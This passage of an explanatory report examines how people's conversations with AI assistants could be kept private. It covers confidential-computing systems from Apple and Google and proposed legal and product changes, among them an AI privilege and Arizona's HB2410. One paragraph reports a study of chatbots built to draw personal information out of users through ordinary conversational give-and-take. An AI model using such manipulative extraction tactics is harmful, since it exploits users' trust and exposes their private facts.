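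A local assistant keeps chats on the user's computer instead of sending them to a provider. Police with a warrant can still search the computer, an opponent in a lawsuit can request the chats, and the duty to preserve evidence covers them. The warehouse worker who shares a laptop with his parents would gain nothing from running a local assistant on it, because they could still find his chats there.

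### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing is a way to run software on someone else's server while keeping its owner from reading the data. An ordinary assistant decrypts messages on servers that its staff control. A confidential one decrypts them only inside a sealed part of the machine, after the user's device has checked what software is running there. This check is called remote attestation. In a typical design, the process works like this:

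1. The server's processor sets aside an area of memory, encrypts it and blocks other software on the machine from reading it.
2. As a program loads into that area, the hardware calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the server sends the signed result to the user's phone.
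4. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the message so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. If either fails, the phone sends nothing.
6. The model inside the sealed area writes an answer, encrypts it and returns it to the phone.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program protects privacy. A program could pass every check and still save each message, so users need someone independent to inspect the code.

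Apple introduced its version in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets the rule that nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, may see the data, and that no data may remain after the answer, even in logs. Apple also promised to publish every version of the software it uses, and its devices refuse to send data to a server running anything else. Willison (2024), a software developer, considered this the most impressive part because it addresses the risk that a later code change will quietly break the privacy rule.

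In 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, which use chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware the system uses. For the most sensitive components, technology from at least two independent manufacturers must verify the software, so one compromised supplier should not be enough to expose users. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. It said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

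Google launched its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 to run Gemini models on Google's chips. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes the same combination of attestation and encryption. The first features to use it were suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Apple's system also serves the AI features built into Apple devices, so neither system protects someone who types a diagnosis into the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude app.

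The security company NCC Group (2025) examined Google's design and found that it gives strong protection against a dishonest employee but depends on Google's own hardware and central control. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) quotes NCC Group's conclusion that Google had limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

Apple publishes its software, which makes a secret change of policy harder because outsiders who inspect the software could find it. Users of either system must also trust the chip makers, since a faulty or stolen signing key could make a false attestation look genuine. Attackers can sometimes learn what a sealed area is doing from outside signs such as timing. The promise to keep nothing holds only while the company uses the system to answer questions. *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security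 firm Trail of Bits, points out that training a model on the data would mean retaining it.

If the system works as described, the company keeps no text and so has none to hand over in response to a warrant, even if it knows who the user is. Redaction can't provide this protection. The user's phone, or any app that saves a history, may still hold a copy of the conversation.

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove much of the need to trust the provider, because the provider would compute on the message without decrypting it. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that this takes 10,000 to 100,000 times the normal running time, so an answer that now takes one second would take about 2.8 to 28 hours.

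## Judging proposals to change the products and the law

Most people who ask an assistant about a diagnosis or an arrest will never install redaction software or run a model at home. Companies and legislators could protect them by default, and researchers, lawyers and politicians have proposed several ways to do so. The proposals differ in whether they protect against leaks, sales of data, police warrants or discovery in civil cases.

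### Asking before a fact enters memory

Zaman and Hoque, who found that ChatGPT saved most facts without being asked, want assistants to show a short notice in the conversation whenever they save a health fact. The notice might read "Saved to health context: Hypertension" and have buttons to undo or edit the entry. This is weaker than asking first, because the fact stays in memory unless the user reacts, and someone worried about a symptom may ignore the notice. In Zaman and Hoque's own tests, ChatGPT's existing "memory updated" notice did not always appear.

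They also want users to be able to block whole categories of information, so that an assistant could remember someone's writing style but not her illnesses. Their list covers health, finances and precise location, but it should also include criminal charges and immigration status.

Either change could stop a diagnosis from resurfacing in front of a partner months later, but the original conversation would remain in the chat history, where a thief, a buyer or the police could still read it.

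### Deleting chats by default

In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins (2025), a law professor at American University, proposes that providers keep conversations only briefly by default and train on sensitive ones only if the user opts in. He does not say how long providers should keep them. Suppose a provider deleted every chat after 30 days unless the user chose to keep it. If a woman asked about abortion pills in March, the conversation would be deleted without her having to do anything. In September, it would not be there for someone who stole her password, a company that bought the provider, or police with a warrant to find.

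A court order or a police request to preserve an account can override automatic deletion. Deletion could also destroy evidence that someone in a legal dispute has a duty to keep, and some users, such as a patient who tracks her symptoms for a year, want a long record.

### Warnings before a message is sent

Experiments suggest that warnings can change what people disclose, but none of them tested whether a warning stops someone from typing a diagnosis.

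Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, built a copy of ChatGPT with a panel that appeared when a user tried to send names, addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers or dates of birth. The panel highlighted these details, and the user could replace each one with a label, a fake value or a vaguer description, or send the message unchanged. Ten computer science students used the copy to summarise texts and draft emails, first without the panel and then, a few days later, with it. They concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy in the first session, but protected more details when they had the panel, sometimes by editing the text themselves.

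Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The researchers also supplied the details, so the students had little of their own to lose. The panel ignored health and financial information so that the researchers could see whether students would protect more than it flagged. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) concludes that such panels could gradually teach people about privacy, but that much depends on the interface's design.

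*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) compared two ways of letting people correct what they had said, in a larger experiment where a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could not edit their answers afterwards, a second could edit them freely, and a third used software that marked identifying details and suggested replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The suggestions significantly reduced the identifying details people left in, and the answers stayed about as clear and relevant. People who edited freely sometimes added new personal details. All three groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, so users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a tool protects them.

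This suggests that a warning should mark the exact words and offer a replacement, since a general reminder to be careful leaves the user to find the problem. But the chatbot in the interview experiment received the details before anyone edited them. To prevent this, a commercial assistant would have to check the text on the user's device and show its warning before sending the message. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people start dismissing the warnings, and in a long conversation about an illness, almost every message could trigger one.

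### Assistants that ask for less

A chatbot's design can also lead people to reveal more. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to extract personal facts and found that people disclosed significantly more to them. The most effective ones used the give-and-take of ordinary conversation, which kept users from noticing the risk. The experiment did not test an assistant designed to ask for less, though such an assistant would plausibly receive less personal information.

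Assistants should ask narrower questions rather than fewer, since attorneys in the Berkeley audit complained more often that chatbots asked too few questions than too many. If someone wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe, the assistant could ask whether she takes a blood thinner instead of asking for a list of all her medicines. It could ask a tenant for the state and the date on the eviction notice, and tell him not to upload the whole document. Providers have a reason to resist this change, because they promote personal context as a way to make their products more useful.

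As with redaction, the facts the answer depends on would stay exposed to all four routes.

### Altman's case for an AI privilege

Companies can reverse changes to their products, so some proposals would change the law instead. The best known is the "AI privilege" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on X in June 2025, about three weeks after the court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argued that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because it has decided that this serves everyone's interests. People now take the same problems to AI, he argued, so those conversations need the same level of protection. He said OpenAI was pressing policymakers for this protection.

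Altman would keep some exceptions. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and people might review threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or preparations for a massive cyberattack.

OpenAI would benefit from such a privilege, which might have spared it the demand for 20 million chats in the New York Times case. "Companies always prefer to have rules that shield them from liability," the law professor Peter Swire told Quartz in *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. Altman could still be right, but OpenAI's interest makes it important who controls the privilege. If only the user can claim it, a family suing over a chatbot's dangerous advice can still produce the conversation, but if the company can claim it too, the company could hide evidence of its product's faults.

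### Robbins's case against it

Robbins replies that privilege protects relationships, not subjects. He says every recognised privilege has four elements: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the listener, a protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify the lost evidence. A lawyer can lose her licence for betraying a client, but a chatbot has no licence, and its maker can rewrite its privacy promises.

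He also points out that a court can order people to produce their private diaries, which can be as intimate as any chat. Under an AI privilege, a man's account of his drinking would be protected if he typed it to a chatbot but not if he wrote it in a notebook.

A legislature can create a privilege for conversations with AI, even though the privileges courts have recognised so far require a human relationship. Those privileges date from a time when only people could give this kind of advice, which is a good reason for judges not to stretch them to cover AI. Robbins's fourth element is harder to answer. When the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it could rely on near-uniform state laws and a clinical consensus that treatment needs confidentiality. Robbins finds no comparable evidence that people need a privilege before they will use AI.

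### What courts would lose

A new privilege for chatbot conversations would remove evidence that courts can now use, because people already confide in chatbots while doubting that their chats will stay private. Supporters of privilege sometimes argue that it deprives courts of little evidence, since clients would not make damaging statements without it, but that argument is weak for chatbots.

For example, a broad privilege might have kept the Missouri student's question about the damaged cars out of court, since a client could ask a lawyer the same thing in confidence. The privilege would probably not protect someone who asks how to commit or conceal a crime, because attorney-client privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

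But fear of exposure does silence some people, including some of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed about abortion. More people may hold back as they hear about chats appearing in court. This evidence supports protecting particular subjects that people have good reason to fear discussing, but it comes from too few people to justify a privilege for every intimate conversation.

Robbins also warns of "laundering", in which someone passes ordinary business documents through a chatbot to hide them from an opponent. A well-written law could prevent this by protecting only the conversation, as attorney-client privilege does. Deciding which conversations to protect would be harder, because legal questions often come up partway through a chat, and a judge might have to divide one conversation into protected and unprotected parts.

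### Using the privilege that already exists

Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that courts can protect many legal conversations without a new privilege. Attorney-client privilege already covers some exchanges with outsiders, such as interpreters, if those exchanges are necessary for a lawyer to help the client. Roth and Wexler point out that the client, not just the lawyer, can choose the interpreter, and that Robbins and others overlook this. A defendant who used a chatbot to organise his account before meeting his lawyer might therefore qualify, even if the lawyer never told him to.

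They reject the simpler argument that a chatbot is a tool like Google Docs. People consult chatbots to gain expertise, and treating chatbots as notepads would protect even pointless questions. They also think a provider's use of chats for training should not automatically defeat the privilege, because the law requires only reasonable steps to keep a communication confidential.

Roth and Wexler's strongest reason is access to justice. Public defenders in San Francisco have risked jail for contempt by refusing more cases, and clients of overworked lawyers may need help their lawyers have no time to give. But the lawyers in the leading cases lacked a skill, such as a foreign language, rather than time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned the language. Some courts may not accept this, since one federal appeals court requires the outsider to be "nearly indispensable".

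A necessity test also gives users little certainty, because a defendant deciding whether to describe his arrest to Claude can't know whether a judge will later consider the conversation necessary. For someone without a lawyer, Roth and Wexler rely on work-product protection instead. Neither protection would cover an ordinary conversation about depression.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* raises a problem for both sides, which is that hiding chats from a court is hard to justify while the provider reads them for advertising or training. A credible privilege might have to forbid providers from looking at protected chats, or require technology that prevents it. Altman says OpenAI is developing features to keep data private even from its own employees, but those features would need an exception for human review of dangerous conversations.

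### Arizona's HB2410

Arizona came closest to testing the idea with *House Bill 2410* (2026), whose one operative sentence made a communication with an AI privileged if it would have been privileged "had the person sought the advice from a human professional". The bill did not define artificial intelligence and placed no duty on providers.

The bill's scope would have depended on existing Arizona law. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026), state privileges cover lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals. The bill had no exceptions of its own, but its wording seems to include the existing ones, such as the exception to the behavioural health privilege when a client's condition shows a clear and imminent danger to himself or others. People who sue over their own health normally give up privilege for the relevant medical records, so the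 teenager who sued the social media companies would probably have gained little from a law like this.

The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican and a lawyer, argued that people need to lay out all the facts, including things they did wrong, to get good advice. Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*, reports that Kolodin wanted courts to work out the details because a part-time legislature can't keep up with AI. That explains why the bill was short. But someone using a chatbot would not have known the limits of the privilege until judges had decided enough cases.

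The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February 2026. The Senate's judiciary committee held it on 11 March without a vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June. Even if it had become law, it would not have applied to federal prosecutions, immigration cases or most claims under federal law, because federal courts generally use their own privilege rules for those.

A privilege would not have stopped police from collecting chats either. Roth and Wexler note that privilege does not block a valid warrant, although a court can have someone filter out privileged material before investigators read it. In June 2026, the judge in *United States v. Kim* rejected a defendant's attempt to use privilege to block a warrant for his ChatGPT prompts.

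### A duty of confidentiality on providers

Robbins would rather regulate what providers do with conversations. He proposes laws for situations in which people predictably reveal very sensitive facts, such as mental health support and help after a sexual assault. Providers would have to limit what they collect and reuse, store it securely and submit to independent audits. Courts could still get the chats under a judge's supervision. Regulators would also penalise misleading claims of confidentiality, possibly including the assurances that Character.AI's chatbot gave its users.

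A duty on providers to protect sensitive conversations addresses the sale and careless storage of data, which a privilege does not. It is easier to apply to a crisis service than to ChatGPT, where a request for a recipe can turn into a conversation about an eating disorder. A duty covering every conversation would remove the need to decide which ones are sensitive, but it would cost providers more.

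Several bills would impose parts of such a duty. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills about chatbots this year. A New Jersey Assembly committee advanced one of them, A5607, on 19 October. The bill, based on a model bill that EPIC helped write, would limit the use of chats for training, targeted advertising and harmful profiling. In Congress, Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would require privacy safeguards for minors (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A New York Senate bill takes almost the opposite approach to Arizona's and would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice reserved for licensed professionals (Keckley, 2026, *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators*). That liability might reduce disclosure by making chatbots refuse to help, but refusals would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

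The U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) is the proposal that targets data sales most directly. It would ban data brokers from selling health data, and anyone from selling it to them, unless the person it concerns gives a valid authorisation. Its definition of health data expressly includes prompts typed into an AI system. Individuals could sue, and a company could face a penalty of up to 15% of its parent's annual revenue. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the bill in June, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's version in July. Both went to committees.

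The act would apply to a browser extension that passed health conversations to a data broker. It probably would not stop the sale of Character.AI to a company that keeps the service running, since that buyer is not obviously a broker. If the buyer later resold the old chats, it could become a broker, because the act defines a broker as a business that sells data it did not collect directly from people. The act does not restrict warrants or discovery, and it does not cover legal conversations that reveal nothing about health or location.

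### Extending HIPAA

Congress could also extend HIPAA to consumer chatbots, which none of these bills would do. Providers would then have to secure health data, report breaches and get written authorisation before selling the data. But the International Center for Law & Economics points out that HIPAA allows disclosure under court orders and some subpoenas, so the police and opposing lawyers could still obtain conversations. HIPAA also lets a healthcare business transfer its records to a buyer that will be bound by the same rules.

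HIPAA suits a hospital, where almost every patient file is a health record. If it covered a general-purpose assistant, the provider would have to identify the health conversations among millions of others or treat every conversation as a medical record. Protecting only the health conversations would not help someone asking about a criminal charge.

### Limiting bulk discovery

In the New York Times case, OpenAI's offer to search the 20 million chats itself would have protected most of the users who had nothing to do with the dispute. But it would have let OpenAI, which was accused of copying, decide what its opponents could see. An independent expert could do the search instead.

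Courts could also order smaller samples. If one chat in 10,000 reproduces a news article, a random sample of 20 million chats would contain about 2,000 that do, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. A sample of one million would contain about 100, enough to estimate it to within about 20%. If the samples came from 20 billion logged chats, the chance that someone with 75 chats had at least one included would be about 7% with the larger sample and 0.4% with the smaller one. The smaller sample might be enough to show how often copying happens, but not to find copies of particular articles.

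Robbins notes that judges can already limit requests, order redaction and review documents privately. Requiring them to try the narrowest option first would protect bystanders, but not someone whose own lawsuit makes her chats relevant.

### Which routes each proposal closes

The table shows how far each proposal would close the four routes if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Leak | Sale | Warrant | Civil discovery |
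|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before saving to memory | Open, because the chat remains | Open | Open | Open |
| Short retention by default | Closed for deleted chats | Closed for deleted chats | Closed for deleted chats, unless police had them preserved | Closed for deleted chats, unless a duty to keep them had begun |
| Warnings before sending | Closed for details the user removes | Closed for details the user removes | Closed for details the user removes | Closed for details the user removes |
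| Asking only for necessary facts | Closed for facts the user never sends | Closed for facts the user never sends | Closed for facts the user never sends | Closed for facts the user never sends |
| AI privilege, as in HB2410 | Open | Open | Police can seize chats but may be unable to use them | Mostly closed in state-law cases |
| Duty of confidentiality | Partly closed by security rules | Closed if the duty covers business transfers | Open, under a judge's supervision | Open, under a judge's supervision |
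| Health and Location Data Protection Act | Open | Closed for health data sold to or by brokers | Open | Open |
| HIPAA extension | Partly closed for health data | Mostly closed for health data, except when the business changes hands | Open | Open |
| Limits on bulk discovery | Open | Open | Open | Mostly closed for bystanders, open for the parties |
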